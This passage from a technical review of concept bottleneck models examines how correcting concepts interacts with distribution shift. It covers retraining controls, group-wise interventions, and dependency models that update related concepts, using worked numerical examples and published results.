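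The shuffled-label control in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* matches the edit in the number of raised concepts per image and in the overall frequencies of concepts. But shuffled concepts seldom describe a real bird, so any fall in accuracy under this control may come from implausible combinations as well as from false values.

### Retraining the label predictor

If *f* fails on edited vectors because it was not trained on any, training a new *f* on them should solve the problem. The idea comes from research on which pixels an image classifier relies on. A common test deletes the pixels that some method ranks as important and measures how far accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that images with deleted pixels differ from the training images, so accuracy could fall even if the pixels were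 unimportant.

Their alternative, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the pixels with the average colour in both the training and the test images, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. On ImageNet, the ordinary network scored 76.68% on intact images and 0.5% on images with a random 90% of the pixels replaced. Networks trained on such images scored 63.53%. The ordinary network therefore lost about 63 of the 76 points because the altered images were unfamiliar, and only about 13 because information was missing.

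They also tested the method on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. They deliberately ranked the useless inputs as most important. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell as they removed inputs in this order, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all 12 useless inputs.

To apply this to concepts, the experimenter freezes the encoder and makes edited vectors from the training photographs, with true values for the corrected concepts and predictions for the rest. They then train a new *f* to predict the usual labels from these vectors and repeat the original test edits. If a well-trained new *f* still does badly, the vectors probably lack the necessary information. In Verghese and colleagues' coin-flip example, no label predictor could undo the damage of a correction that left the residual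 unchanged.

If the harm disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the retrained predictor is a different model. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) makes this objection in a study of deleting words from text. If a model becomes less confident after a deletion, the deletion clearly caused the change. But asking what the model would have done if such texts had been familiar means asking about a model with different training data. Hooker and colleagues accept that the retrained network isn't the original one, but argue that if accuracy still falls after retraining, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original too.

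In Koh and colleagues' x-ray model with the drifted concepts, for example, a new *f* trained on the true measurements would probably use them well, and full correction would no longer raise the error, but the encoder's concepts would be just as unfaithful as before. A retrained *f* can even do well with concepts that mean nothing. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* shows that a classifier can reach competitive accuracy using random combinations of an image network's internal values, because it can recover the original values from them.

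*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) identifies a related problem with ROAR. Blurring the maps that mark important pixels improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add information about the network. The shape of the deleted area also affected accuracy. After the researchers deleted half of each bird photograph, retrained networks scored 71% if the deleted pixels were scattered at random and 28% if they formed one random rectangle. Neither pattern used any knowledge of the original network. Accuracy after retraining depends on the information left in the input, which may differ from what the original network used.

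The pattern of concept edits can also leak information. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev mention that the shape of a deleted area can reveal an image's class. Similarly, if the experimenter corrects only the concepts that the encoder got wrong, the exact zeros and ones among the other probabilities mark its mistakes. The encoder may make different mistakes on different species, so a retrained *f* could learn to recognise the species from this pattern. Choosing at random which concepts to overwrite, whether or not they are wrong, avoids the problem.

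Hase and colleagues still think unfamiliar inputs are a problem, but for a different reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data, but the model's response to an unfamiliar input also depends on its random starting weights and on design choices. They imagine a language model that learns to judge the sentiment of single words. One way to measure a word's importance is to replace it with a "mask" symbol, but that symbol never appeared in the training data for this task. The measured importance therefore depends partly on an output that the data didn't shape.

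This suggests another control, closer to the original model. The experimenter trains *f* several times on its usual vectors, changing only the random start, and applies the same edits to each copy. If the copies agree on plausible vectors but disagree on implausible ones, as P, Q and R do, the training data hasn't determined the response to the implausible ones. Agreement on the implausible vectors is less informative, because training from small weights can lead every copy to the same harmful solution.

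Hase and colleagues' own remedy is to train the model they want to explain on texts with most of the words removed, as well as on intact texts, so that they don't need a second model. Accuracy on intact texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words improved by up to 22.9 points. The equivalent for concept models is to train *f* on partly corrected vectors from the start.

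### A worked audit

In an invented example, an experimenter finds 400 photographs on which a sequentially trained model got "red wing" wrong, and corrects that concept in each. In 100 of them, the loss rises by more than a threshold chosen in advance, so 25% of the edits are harmful. Under the usual reading, the concept looks unreliable.

The experimenter then sorts the edits by plausibility and repeats the 100 implausible ones. In the repeat, the experimenter corrects the related concepts first, then makes the wing edit and measures only the effect of that edit. The last two rows of the table show alternative outcomes of the repeat.

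| Edits | Number | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 300 | 15 (5%) |
| Implausible | 100 | 85 (85%) |
| Implausible edits repeated, outcome A | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Implausible edits repeated, outcome B | 100 | 80 (80%) |

The gap between 5% for the plausible edits and 85% for the implausible ones is too large to be chance. If the edits are independent, the 95% intervals are about 3–8% and 77–91%. A concept that had lost its meaning altogether would probably have done more harm in the 300 plausible cases. But the 100 implausible edits may come from harder photographs, so sorting the edits by plausibility doesn't by itself establish that the implausible combinations caused the harm.

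Outcome A is strong evidence that most of the harm depended on the wrong values of the related concepts. The photographs and the inserted wing value are the same as before, yet at least 75 of the 85 harmful edits are no longer harmful.

It would be too early to call the concept faithful. A wing edit that has no effect also counts as harmless, so the experimenter needs to measure benefit as well as harm. Lai and colleagues do this by splitting the change in loss, Δℓ, into two averages:

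$$\mathcal H = \mathbb E\big[\max(\Delta\ell, 0)\big] \qquad\qquad \mathcal G = \mathbb E\big[\max(-\Delta\ell, 0)\big]$$

The harm 𝓗 averages the increases in loss and the useful gain 𝓖 averages the decreases, so the loss after correction equals the loss before it plus 𝓗 minus 𝓖. Reducing harm can reduce useful gain by more. Lai and colleagues compared two training methods on breast-ultrasound images, starting from the same predictions. In all 21 comparisons, the method with less harm also had less useful gain, and the difference in useful gain was larger than the difference in harm. On one set of images, harm fell by 0.039 and useful gain by 0.073.

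In outcome A, if 80 of the 90 harmless edits clearly lower the loss, *f* is using the wing value roughly as its name suggests. If 80 of them change nothing, *f* may be ignoring the wing, or the related concepts may already determine the label.

Outcome B counts against shift, because at least 65 edits were harmful both times, even though the related concepts were right the second time. The experimenter should first check that the vectors in the repeat became plausible. If they did, an unseen combination can't be the main cause of the harm.

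Even then, outcome B doesn't show that "red wing" is unfaithful in general, because the concept caused little harm in the other 300 photographs. The 80 failures may have something else in common, such as a species with a wrong annotation or a residual that still favours the old label. Sensible next tests would be to insert wrong values and to choose the inserted numbers differently. The case for an unfaithful concept would be much stronger if about 80% of the plausible edits had also been harmful.

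In both outcomes, the repeated edits start from a different prediction. Correcting the related concepts usually lowers the loss, so the wing edit can then reduce it by less and increase it by more. Lai and colleagues found that one of their ultrasound comparisons reversed when they changed the shared starting prediction, so it is worth reporting the loss before and after each edit as well as the difference.

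### Results that stay ambiguous

Some models fit both explanations. Suppose *f* has learned to count a red wing as evidence for "cardinal" only if the crown is also red. This rule works for every bird in the toy task because none has a red wing without a red crown. But if someone corrects the wing of a cardinal while the crown is still wrong, *f* doesn't count the corrected wing as evidence. One could attribute this to the combination being absent from *f*'s training data, or to *f* having learned a false dependency between the two concepts and so not using "red wing" in its ordinary sense.

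Both descriptions are accurate, and testing more edits on the same model won't give a reason to prefer either. Verghese and colleagues suggest that harmful corrections often reflect dependencies of this kind, including dependencies on the encoder's errors. They compare this to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a pattern that holds in its training data but fails elsewhere. Whether such a concept is unfaithful depends on whether its meaning has to hold for birds unlike any in the training data.

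The ambiguity can also come from the concept labels. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* considers labels generated by a vision-language model that always marks "sky" and "clouds" together. An encoder trained on these labels learns to predict clouds whenever it detects sky, so its "clouds" value is unfaithful. If *f* is trained on the same labels, its training data also contains no examples of sky without clouds. Correcting "clouds" to 0 for a photograph of a clear sky therefore changes an unfaithful concept value and gives *f* a combination that was absent from its training data.

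The controls could make this look like a pure case of distribution shift. The harm would occur mostly in the implausible edits, and retraining *f* on correctly edited vectors could remove it. Changing the order of corrections would not help, because every vector for a clear sky is unfamiliar to *f*. To detect the unfaithful concept, the experimenter needs to check whether the encoder still predicts clouds on human-labeled photographs of clear skies.

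## Correcting concepts in groups

Correcting one wing colour at a time can leave a bird with two wing colours or none. A group-wise intervention avoids this by replacing all the wing colours in one step, and most correction experiments on the bird data work this way. A corrected wing can still be inconsistent with an uncorrected crown, and replacing several concepts at once makes it harder to tell which one improved the label.

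### One question per group

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* explains that a property with *k* possible values is usually split into *k* separate yes/no concepts. A group contains all the concepts for one property. To correct a group, a person answers one question, such as "what colour is the wing?". The experimenter sets the concept for that colour to "present" and the concepts for all other wing colours to "absent", then reruns the label predictor *f*.

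Koh and colleagues corrected the bird concepts in groups because many of them describe the same underlying property, and someone who sees a red wing would just say "red". They asked about the groups in random order and had to correct several before accuracy rose much, probably because many of the questions were irrelevant to the bird in the photograph. They had ranked the knee x-ray concepts by how much correcting each one helped on a validation set, but they couldn't do the same for the bird concepts because they had retrained the bird models on the validation photographs.

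They write in the main text that they replaced a value only if the photograph showed that part of the bird, but in the appendix that they set the concepts of hidden parts to 0. The first rule keeps the encoder's predictions for a hidden wing, while the second deletes the wing's colour and pattern. Zeroing did damage in Shin and colleagues' experiment, so anyone comparing two published correction curves should check which rule produced each one.

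Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues adopted the same procedure for concept embedding models, with 28 groups, and corrected the same randomly selected groups in every model they compared. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still draws groups at random and averages the results over five repetitions. In *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2026) treat each group as a single attribute with several possible values and correct whole attributes by default.

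### Counting questions or counting concepts

Shin and colleagues halved the species error by correcting 11 of the 28 groups in random order, or 7 when they started with the most uncertain groups. Yet they concluded that group edits generally help less than individual edits on the same budget. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) seem to find the opposite in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*. In their model, CREAM, about 20 group edits on the bird data helped as much as almost 90 individual ones.

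The two results largely agree once we convert them to the same units. The 112 concepts in 28 groups average four per group. Kalampalikis and colleagues count 27 groups, which makes the average slightly higher.

| Result | Individual edits | Group edits | Concepts in those groups (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error halved, random order | 43 | 11 | 44 |
| Error halved, most uncertain first | 12 | 7 | 28 |
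| Equal gain in CREAM, random order | almost 90 | about 20 | 83 |

In random order, correcting a group helps about as much as correcting four separate concepts, which is how many it contains. Shin and colleagues also found that random order was the exception to their conclusion. When the most uncertain values are corrected first, 12 individual edits help as much as about 28 edits made in groups. These estimates assume groups of average size, so the real numbers could differ somewhat.

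The difference arises because most values in a group are already right. If the encoder mistakes a red wing for a black one, only "red" and "black" are wrong, and overwriting the other colours changes little. Someone who chooses concepts by uncertainty can often pick out the two doubtful values, while someone who chooses at random mostly overwrites correct values, whether they work in groups or not.

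Suppose a wing has one of four equally likely colours. The answer to "what colour is the wing?" gives 2 bits of information, while the answer to "is the wing red?" gives 0.81 bits on average. But the first question fills in four concepts, so it gives only 0.5 bits per concept, which is less than the yes/no question gives for its one concept.

When a group's values are exclusive, counting questions seems to reflect the real effort better than counting concepts. Shin and colleagues estimated that a correction takes about 0.7 seconds per concept by dividing the time crowdworkers spent on a group by the number of concepts in it. By that estimate, "is the wing red?" takes a fraction of the time of "what colour is the wing?", although a person has to find the wing and look at it to answer either. Shin and colleagues do say that group edits may be efficient when the values are exclusive.

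Even when we count questions, the advantage of 7 groups over 12 individual concepts may be smaller than it looks. If the encoder can't distinguish red from black, both concepts are uncertain, and a person can settle both with one look. If the 12 concepts came in such pairs, they would cover only six properties.

Shin and colleagues' method of ranking groups may also have disadvantaged group edits. They gave each group the average score of its members, which they suspect loses useful information for some ranking rules. For example, ranking by each concept's contribution to the label worked better than random order for individual concepts but not for groups.

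Averaging entropy within groups can also rank them in the wrong order of uncertainty. For example, if the encoder gives red a probability of 0.45, black 0.55 and each of four other colours 0.01, the average entropy of the group is 0.38 bits. A group of two values with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.47 bits, so it would rank first, even though the encoder is fairly sure of its answer. Treating each group as one question with one answer gives about 1.3 bits for the colours and 0.47 for the pair, so the colours rank first, which is more sensible.

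### What grouping repairs and what it leaves

A group edit swaps one valid colour for another, which gave the right result in all three predictors of the wing-colour example.

Grouping also reduces the number of mixtures that an incomplete correction can produce. Suppose again that the encoder outputs the vector of the wrong species, which differs from the right one in ten concepts. If these form five swaps, such as black wing for red wing and long beak for short beak, correcting them in groups can produce only 2⁵ − 2 = 30 intermediate vectors instead of 1,022. Each of the 30 describes a conceivable bird, perhaps with the wings of one species and the beak of another. These combinations may still be absent from the training data, so they could still cause harm.

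Verghese and colleagues define harm for any set of corrected concepts, including a group. In their bird experiments they corrected one concept at a time, so some of the harmful states they found may have represented birds with two wing colours or none. Repeating the experiments with whole groups corrected together would show how many of the harmful states arose this way.

Grouping changes nothing in the cardinal, tanager and crow task because "red wing" and "red crown" belong to different groups. Correcting the shaded cardinal's wing still gives (1, 0.2). The harmful wing edit in the control experiments was already a group edit.

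Chen and Zhao describe an earlier design, the neural probabilistic circuit, in which this limitation is easy to see. The model predicts a probability for every value of each attribute and considers all combinations of values. After a person corrects attribute *j* to its true value *a\*ⱼ*, the weight of a combination *a* is

$$P(a \mid x) = \mathbf 1[a_j = a_j^*]\prod_{k\neq j} P(a_k \mid x)$$

Every combination has exactly one wing colour, but correcting the wing leaves the predictions for other attributes unchanged. If the shaded cardinal's wing is corrected to red and its crown still has a predicted 0.2 chance of being red, the model puts 80% of the weight on a red-winged bird without a red crown. Updating the crown prediction as well requires a model of how the groups depend on each other, such as the one by Vandenhirtz and colleagues, in which a single edit updates all correlated concepts.

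Another option is to put wing colour and crown colour into one larger group. The person would then have to answer both questions before rerunning the label predictor. Larger groups leave fewer mixtures, but putting all concepts in one group is the same as full correction.

### Forming the groups

The bird groups are based on shared prefixes in the concept names. Concepts with the same prefix describe the same property, but more than one of them may be true at once. We can check whether they are exclusive by counting how many concepts from the group are present in each training vector. If the count is always one, the concepts are exclusive and cover every case. If it is sometimes zero, the person also needs the option "none of these". If it is sometimes two or more, the question has to allow several answers.

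People correcting concepts in the bird data need a "none of these" option. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the 28 groups mutually exclusive, but a typical species has only about 22 of the 112 concepts, so at least six of its groups must be empty. Because the 112 concepts leave out rare values, a bird with a rare wing colour may have no wing colour in its vector. A person forced to choose one of the listed colours would then introduce an error into a correct vector.

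The encoder can also enforce exclusivity. CREAM applies a softmax to each exclusive group of concepts, which makes the predicted values sum to 1. This reduced leakage on a set of clothing images whose concepts are too few to allow more than 60% accuracy. Without the softmax, one version of the model reached 90.3%, so it must have been using information beyond the concepts. With the softmax it reached 67.6%, although the results varied considerably between runs. However, a softmax can't represent a group in which every concept is absent.

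If the groups aren't clear from the concept names, someone who knows the subject has to define them. The clothing concepts form a tree in which "clothes" branches into tops, bottoms, dresses and outers, and "goods" into accessories and shoes. With one group per branch, an edit could switch on "tops" while "shoes" stayed on, so Kalampalikis and colleagues put all six subcategories in one group. In a version that adds seasons, making the concepts sufficient for the label, accuracy peaked after two group edits or nine individual ones.

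Training labels are more useful for ruling out a proposed group than for finding one. A single bird with two values from the group shows that they aren't mutually exclusive. But with only 200 distinct vectors, many unrelated concepts never occur together, so searching for such pairs would produce meaningless groups. Some datasets have no concepts to group. Kalampalikis and colleagues use seven concepts for celebrity faces, such as "rosy cheeks" and "double chin", and each is a group by itself.

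Where several values can be true, the person has to list all of them. Someone who names only the main colour of a black and white wing would wrongly switch off the other. A group of six colours has seven valid settings if at most one can be present, but 64 if any combination is allowed, and *f* may have trained on only a few of those. Even a complete and correct answer can therefore give *f* a combination outside its training data. Correcting one colour at a time is less risky in such a group, though, because a wing with two colours is valid.

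People may also be unsure of the answer. The crowdworkers who annotated the birds rated their confidence once per group, as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". A single rating doesn't show whether an annotator was hesitating between red and rufous or had no idea. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, instead asked people for a probability for each value in a group, so someone could answer 60% red and 40% rufous.

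Such an answer is more honest but can itself be out of distribution. In experiments with simulated uncertainty, Collins and colleagues found that corrections became much less effective when models trained on labels without uncertainty received uncertain ones. Training with some uncertainty in the labels helped, but too much did harm.

### Crediting a single concept

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports that accuracy rises steadily as more groups are corrected, and takes this as evidence that the models "truly leverage accurate concept information". This is reasonable evidence that *f* responds to the concepts as a whole, but much weaker evidence about a particular concept such as "red wing".

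A group edit supplies information beyond the concept under test. The answer "red" also rules out black and brown, so the label may improve only because the edit switched off "black wing". Several group edits can nearly identify the species. Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes 7.6 bits, so four answers of 2 bits each would be enough if the groups were independent. Real groups overlap, so more answers would be needed, but improvement after many group edits may still show only that *f* can recognise a species from its true description.

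Editing a group of concepts together can also hide the fact that one of them is unfaithful. In the wing-colour example, the scores implied by the labels are 2 for red wings, −2 for black and −1 for brown. Suppose the "red wing" entry has drifted in a jointly trained model, so that inserting the values for a red wing gives −1.5 instead of 2. Black and brown wings still give the correct scores.

| Swap | Change the labels call for | Actual change |
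|---|---|---|
| Black to red | +4 | +0.5 |
| Brown to red | +3 | −0.5 |
| Black to brown | +1 | +1 |

If the encoder usually mistakes red wings for black, most group edits still move the score in the right direction. An experimenter who records only whether the label or loss improved would count wing colour as a success.

The remedy is to compare two valid settings of the same group, with everything else fixed, and to report each pair of values separately. Here both comparisons involving red are wrong and the comparison of black with brown is right, so the error comes from red. A group of *k* exclusive values has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. If *f* is linear, the *k* − 1 comparisons of one value with each of the others are enough, because they determine the rest.

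Both settings also have to be plausible alongside the bird's other concepts, as with the cardinal and the tanager, which differ only in the wing. Such close pairs may be rare among the 200 bird species, so the experimenter may have to use pairs that differ in a few other groups and correct those groups first.

Even this comparison can't always show whether *f* uses a particular entry. Consider a predictor with an intercept of 2 and weights of 0 for red, −4 for black and −3 for brown. It gives the right scores of 2, −2 and −1 without using the red entry, since a red wing gets its score from the intercept when the other two colours are absent. If every wing has exactly one of the three colours, no comparison of valid wings can distinguish this predictor from one that uses the red entry. By the strict definition, "red wing" is unfaithful here because *f* doesn't use it, even though *f* handles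 wing colour correctly. For such a group, it makes more sense to ask whether the whole property is faithful than whether each value is.

Empty groups allow a finer test. If some training species have no listed wing colour, the experimenter can compare "red" with "none". The predictor that ignores the red entry gives both a score of 2, while one that uses it can give them different scores.

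## Updating related concepts with a dependency model

Correcting the wing colours as a group ensures that a bird has only one wing colour, but the crown may still be wrong. A concept-dependency model is meant to fix the crown too. It learns from the training data how concepts vary together. After each correction, it recalculates the uncorrected concepts, and the label predictor *f* receives both the recalculated and the corrected values.

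In the toy task, every bird with a red wing also has a red crown. If a person corrects the shaded cardinal's wing value to 1, a good dependency model raises the crown value from 0.2 to nearly 1, so *f* receives a vector close to a cardinal's instead of (1, 0.2).

Researchers built these models mainly to reduce the number of corrections people have to make. The models might also fix half-corrected vectors, but the evidence for that is much weaker. An update can improve the label without making the vector more plausible, and it can replace a correct value with a wrong one.

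### Realignment

Singhi and colleagues place a small neural network between the edited concept vector and *f*. After each correction, the following happens:

1. The network *v* takes the whole edited vector and outputs a new value for every concept.
2. The corrected concepts return to the values that the person entered, so the network can't overwrite them.
3. *f* predicts the label from the result.
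4. The person next corrects the concept whose updated value is the most uncertain.

If *c̃* is the edited vector and *S* the set of corrected concepts, the updated vector is

$$u_i = \begin{cases} v_i(\tilde c) & \text{if } i \notin S \\ \tilde c_i & \text{if } i \in S \end{cases}$$

The network trains on simulated sequences of corrections and learns to output the true concepts at every step. It needs only the concept annotations that the rest of the model already uses, and the encoder and *f* can stay frozen.

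On the bird data, Singhi and colleagues' sequentially trained model reached 93.9% accuracy once all 28 groups were correct. It needed about 16 corrections to reach that accuracy with realignment, compared with about 24 without. Realignment also reduced the number of corrections needed to bring the concept loss down to a tenth of its initial value from 23 to 11. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 concepts, the model needed 12 corrections instead of 19 to reach 98% accuracy. The gains were smaller on celebrity faces, where accuracy stayed below 38% even after all eight noisy concepts were corrected, because an update can't supply information that the concept set lacks.

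A good part of the saving on the birds comes from choosing better questions, not from better concept vectors alone. When a person confirms a white wing and the network becomes confident about a white belly, the next question can be about something unrelated. In one test, corrections were ordered by the encoder's original predictions, ignoring the updates, and realignment still helped, but much less.

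The realignment network, too, works best on the kinds of partly corrected vector it was trained on. When corrections came in random order, a network trained on corrections in order of uncertainty did notably worse than one trained on random orders.

### Conditioning a normal distribution

In the stochastic concept bottleneck model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues, the update follows from a formula. For each photograph, the encoder predicts a multivariate normal distribution over the concepts' logits, with a mean *μ* and a covariance matrix Σ. Suppose someone corrects the concepts in *S*, and the model assigns them the new logits *η′*. The remaining concepts *R* then have the conditional mean and covariance

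$$\bar\mu = \mu_R + \Sigma_{R,S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\,(\eta'_S - \mu_S) \qquad\qquad \bar\Sigma = \Sigma_{R,R} - \Sigma_{R,S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{S,R}$$

The first formula moves each remaining concept in proportion to its covariance with the corrected ones. The second gives the uncertainty that is left.

Take two concepts with means of −1 and −0.5, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. The encoder considers both of them probably absent. A person then marks the first as present. The effect on the second depends on which logit the model assigns to "present":

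| New logit of the first concept | Shift of the first | New mean of the second | Probability of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| 0.96 (edge of a 95% region) | 1.96 | 1.07 | 0.74 |
| 1.58 (edge of a 99% region) | 2.58 | 1.56 | 0.83 |

In the second row, for instance, the second mean rises by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The second variance falls from 1 to 0.36 in every corrected row. The table shows the probabilities at the mean. The model instead draws many samples from the distribution, turns them into yes/no values and averages *f*'s predictions, which brings the probabilities slightly closer to ½.

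The logit of the corrected concept serves only to calculate this update. The concept itself enters *f* as exactly 1.

### Why the model limits the shift

With a dependency model, using the 95th percentile as a concept's new logit can move the other concepts' logits in the wrong direction. Suppose the encoder already gives the first concept a logit of 3 and the 95th percentile is 2. Confirming that the concept is present then lowers its logit by 1, and the second concept's logit falls by 0.8 when it should have risen or stayed the same.

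A very large shift causes a different problem, because it can outweigh everything that the encoder got from the photograph about the other concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore require the new logit to make the true value more likely than before, and to stay within a confidence region around the prediction:

$$(\eta'_S - \mu_S)^\top\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\,(\eta'_S - \mu_S) \;\le\; \chi^2_{|S|,\,1-\alpha}$$

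The left side is a squared Mahalanobis distance. The model uses the logits within the region that make the person's answers most likely. For a single concept and a 95% region, this moves the logit 1.96 standard deviations toward the answer. The default level is 99%, and the results changed little with other levels. The region also worked better than percentiles on the bird data.

When someone corrects several concepts, the correlation between them affects how far they can shift within the region. In the example, a 95% region allows equal shifts of up to 2.32 if a person marks both concepts as present, but equal and opposite shifts of only up to 0.77 if the person marks one as present and the other as absent. A pair of answers that contradicts the learned correlation therefore has less influence on the remaining concepts.

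None of this limits how unusual the whole concept vector may be, because the region surrounds the model's prediction for one photograph and restricts a number that is never passed to *f*.

Before any correction, modelling the dependencies made little difference to accuracy. The stochastic model classified 69.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 67.7% for a plain bottleneck with yes/no concepts, and concept accuracy was 95.2% compared with 95.0%. As concepts were corrected, both concept and label accuracy rose faster than in the plain bottleneck, especially over the first few corrections. These figures are for a version in which the encoder predicts a covariance matrix for each photograph. A single matrix for the whole dataset is easier to inspect but did slightly worse on photographs.

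### Autoregressive and energy-based models

An earlier design, from *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022), predicts the concepts one after another, each from the photograph and all the previous concepts. Correcting an early concept therefore changes the later ones directly. To update concepts that come before the corrected one, the model draws many complete concept vectors and gives more weight to those that make the corrected values likely.

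This makes the model slow. When Vandenhirtz and colleagues reimplemented it, it took 15 times as long as the other models to process the bird test set. It responded to corrections better than the plain bottleneck but worse than the stochastic model, except when nearly all concepts were correct, where it matched or overtook the stochastic model. They attribute this exception to its independently trained label predictor.

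The model in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* gives each combination of photograph *x*, concepts *c* and label *y* an energy, which is low when they fit together:

$$E(x, c, y) = E_{\text{class}}(x, y) + \lambda_c\,E_{\text{concept}}(x, c) + \lambda_g\,E_{\text{global}}(c, y)$$

To make a prediction, the model searches for the concepts and label with the lowest total energy. After a correction, it holds the corrected concept fixed and searches again over the other concepts and the label. The first term connects the label directly to the photograph, so the label isn't a function of the concepts alone.

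Before any correction, the energy-based model got all 112 concepts right on 71.3% of the bird photographs, compared with 39.6% for the best of the other models. Their average accuracies per concept were much closer, at 97.3% and 96.5%. So on photographs where it made any mistake, the energy-based model got about 10 concepts wrong on average, while the other model got about 6 wrong. We would expect this if the energy-based model usually returns a consistent description of a bird, but sometimes describes the wrong bird.

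### Adding dependencies to a trained model

Training a stochastic model from scratch isn't always possible. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* freezes an existing concept bottleneck model, uses its logits as the means, and trains only a module that predicts the covariance. On the bird data, this took 740 seconds, compared with 8,134 for a full stochastic model.

Averaged over a complete sequence of corrections, label accuracy was 95.5% for the original model, 96.8% with the added covariance and 96.7% for the full stochastic model. The full model still did better with only a few corrections. Training the covariance module on simulated corrections raised the average to 97.0%, but took 14,084 seconds.

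The post-hoc version makes it easier to find out why a correction failed, because it gives exactly the original model's predictions when the covariance module is switched off. An experimenter can therefore make the same edit with and without the update. A jointly trained stochastic model has a different encoder and a different *f* from the plain model, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the update.

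### Updating the residual

Correcting a concept usually leaves the residual unchanged, and Verghese and colleagues' coin-flip example showed how much harm this can do. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) extends the normal distribution to the residual. When someone corrects concepts, the same conditional formula then updates the residual entries that covary with them.

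The residual made a large difference where the concept set was incomplete:

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic model without a residual | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Stochastic model with a residual | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Linear classifier on the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

The first three rows show accuracy before any correction. With all 22 bird concepts corrected, the residual model's accuracy exceeded 90%, more than the linear classifier could achieve from the same concepts. The residual model must therefore have used information from the residual as well as the corrected concepts.

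These gains don't show that updating the residual made the corrections work, because Marcou and colleagues also trained the model with an extra penalty on errors that remain after full correction. With 500 residual entries and no penalty, label accuracy hardly changed however many concepts they corrected, even though the model still had its covariance matrix. With the penalty, corrections worked about as well with 500 entries as with 20.

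One reason may be that the formula uses only the covariance within a single photograph. Marcou and colleagues point out that a concept and a residual entry can vary together across photographs, through their predicted means, yet have almost no covariance within any one photograph. In that case, a correction hardly moves the residual.

This design can represent a repair for the coin-flip example, but the model would still have to learn it in training. In that example, the residual should equal the concept when the omitted coin *U* is 0, and the opposite of the concept when *U* is 1. A single covariance matrix for all inputs would average the two cases to zero and change nothing. Marcou and colleagues use a matrix that depends on the input, which could be positive in the first case and negative in the second, so that the residual flips along with the concept.

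### Statistical and causal updates

All these models treat a correction as evidence. If a doctor marks a patient as having lung cancer, a stochastic model can raise its estimate that the patient smokes. A causal model treats the same edit as an action that sets the value from outside. Giving someone cancer wouldn't make them a smoker, so the estimate for smoking stays the same. If the doctor instead marks the patient as a smoker, both models raise the estimate for cancer.

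For concept corrections, the statistical update is usually the appropriate one. The doctor is reporting a fact about the patient, not changing it, and that fact is evidence about its causes as well as its effects. The difference is even clearer for birds, because wing and belly color both depend on the species and neither causes the other. If someone corrects the wing color to white, a causal model would leave the belly color unchanged, and the vector would remain half-corrected.

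*Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) arranges the concepts and the label in a causal graph and trains neural networks to approximate how each one depends on its causes. Chen and Zhao instead compile the graph into a circuit that calculates the effects of an intervention exactly. The circuit knows how the attributes depend on each other but nothing about the particular photograph, so they combine it with the encoder's predictions:

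$$P(a) \;\propto\; P_{\text{photo}}(a)^{\,1-\alpha}\; P_{\text{graph}}(a)^{\,\alpha}$$

Both factors already contain the corrected value. Suppose a doctor enters "smokes", and the encoder's probability of cancer is still 0.1 while the graph's is 0.6. The combined probability is 0.20 with *α* = 0.3 and 0.54 with *α* = 0.9.

On ordinary test data, Chen and Zhao's model led clearly on only one of four datasets. It did much better on images rotated by 180 degrees, where it beat the next-best model by 23% on pairs of handwritten digits after one correction and by 24% on celebrity faces after two. Rotation had ruined the encoders' predictions, and Chen and Zhao had set *α* to 0.9 for shifted images, which gives the graph most of the weight.

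This is good evidence for relying on background knowledge when the encoder fails, but it does little to distinguish causal from statistical updates. Chen and Zhao corrected the attributes from the top of the graph down, so each attribute's causes were already correct before it was changed. In that order, and with no hidden common causes, both kinds of update give the same probabilities for the remaining attributes. Comparing them would require correcting an effect before its causes. The distribution shift was also in the images, so the experiments don't show whether the causal update helps with unfamiliar concept vectors.

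### Whether the vector becomes plausible

Most of these studies measure how quickly concept accuracy and label accuracy rise with the number of corrections. Neither measure shows that the vectors have become plausible. Correcting a wrong value raises concept accuracy even without an update to related concepts, and a vector with 111 correct values can still have two wing colours.

After a correction, a stochastic model can quite often still produce vectors with two conflicting colours. Suppose the encoder has mistaken a red wing for a black one and gives "red wing" a logit of −2 and "black wing" a logit of 2. Suppose also that both logits have a variance of 1 and their covariance is −0.8, because the model has learned that the two colours rarely go together. When a person marks red as present, the 99% region allows the red logit to rise by 2.58, and the black logit falls to 2 − 0.8 × 2.58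 = −0.06. Black then has a probability of 0.48, so nearly half of the sampled vectors still have both colours. Vandenhirtz and colleagues corrected concepts one at a time, so their experiments could have produced such vectors.

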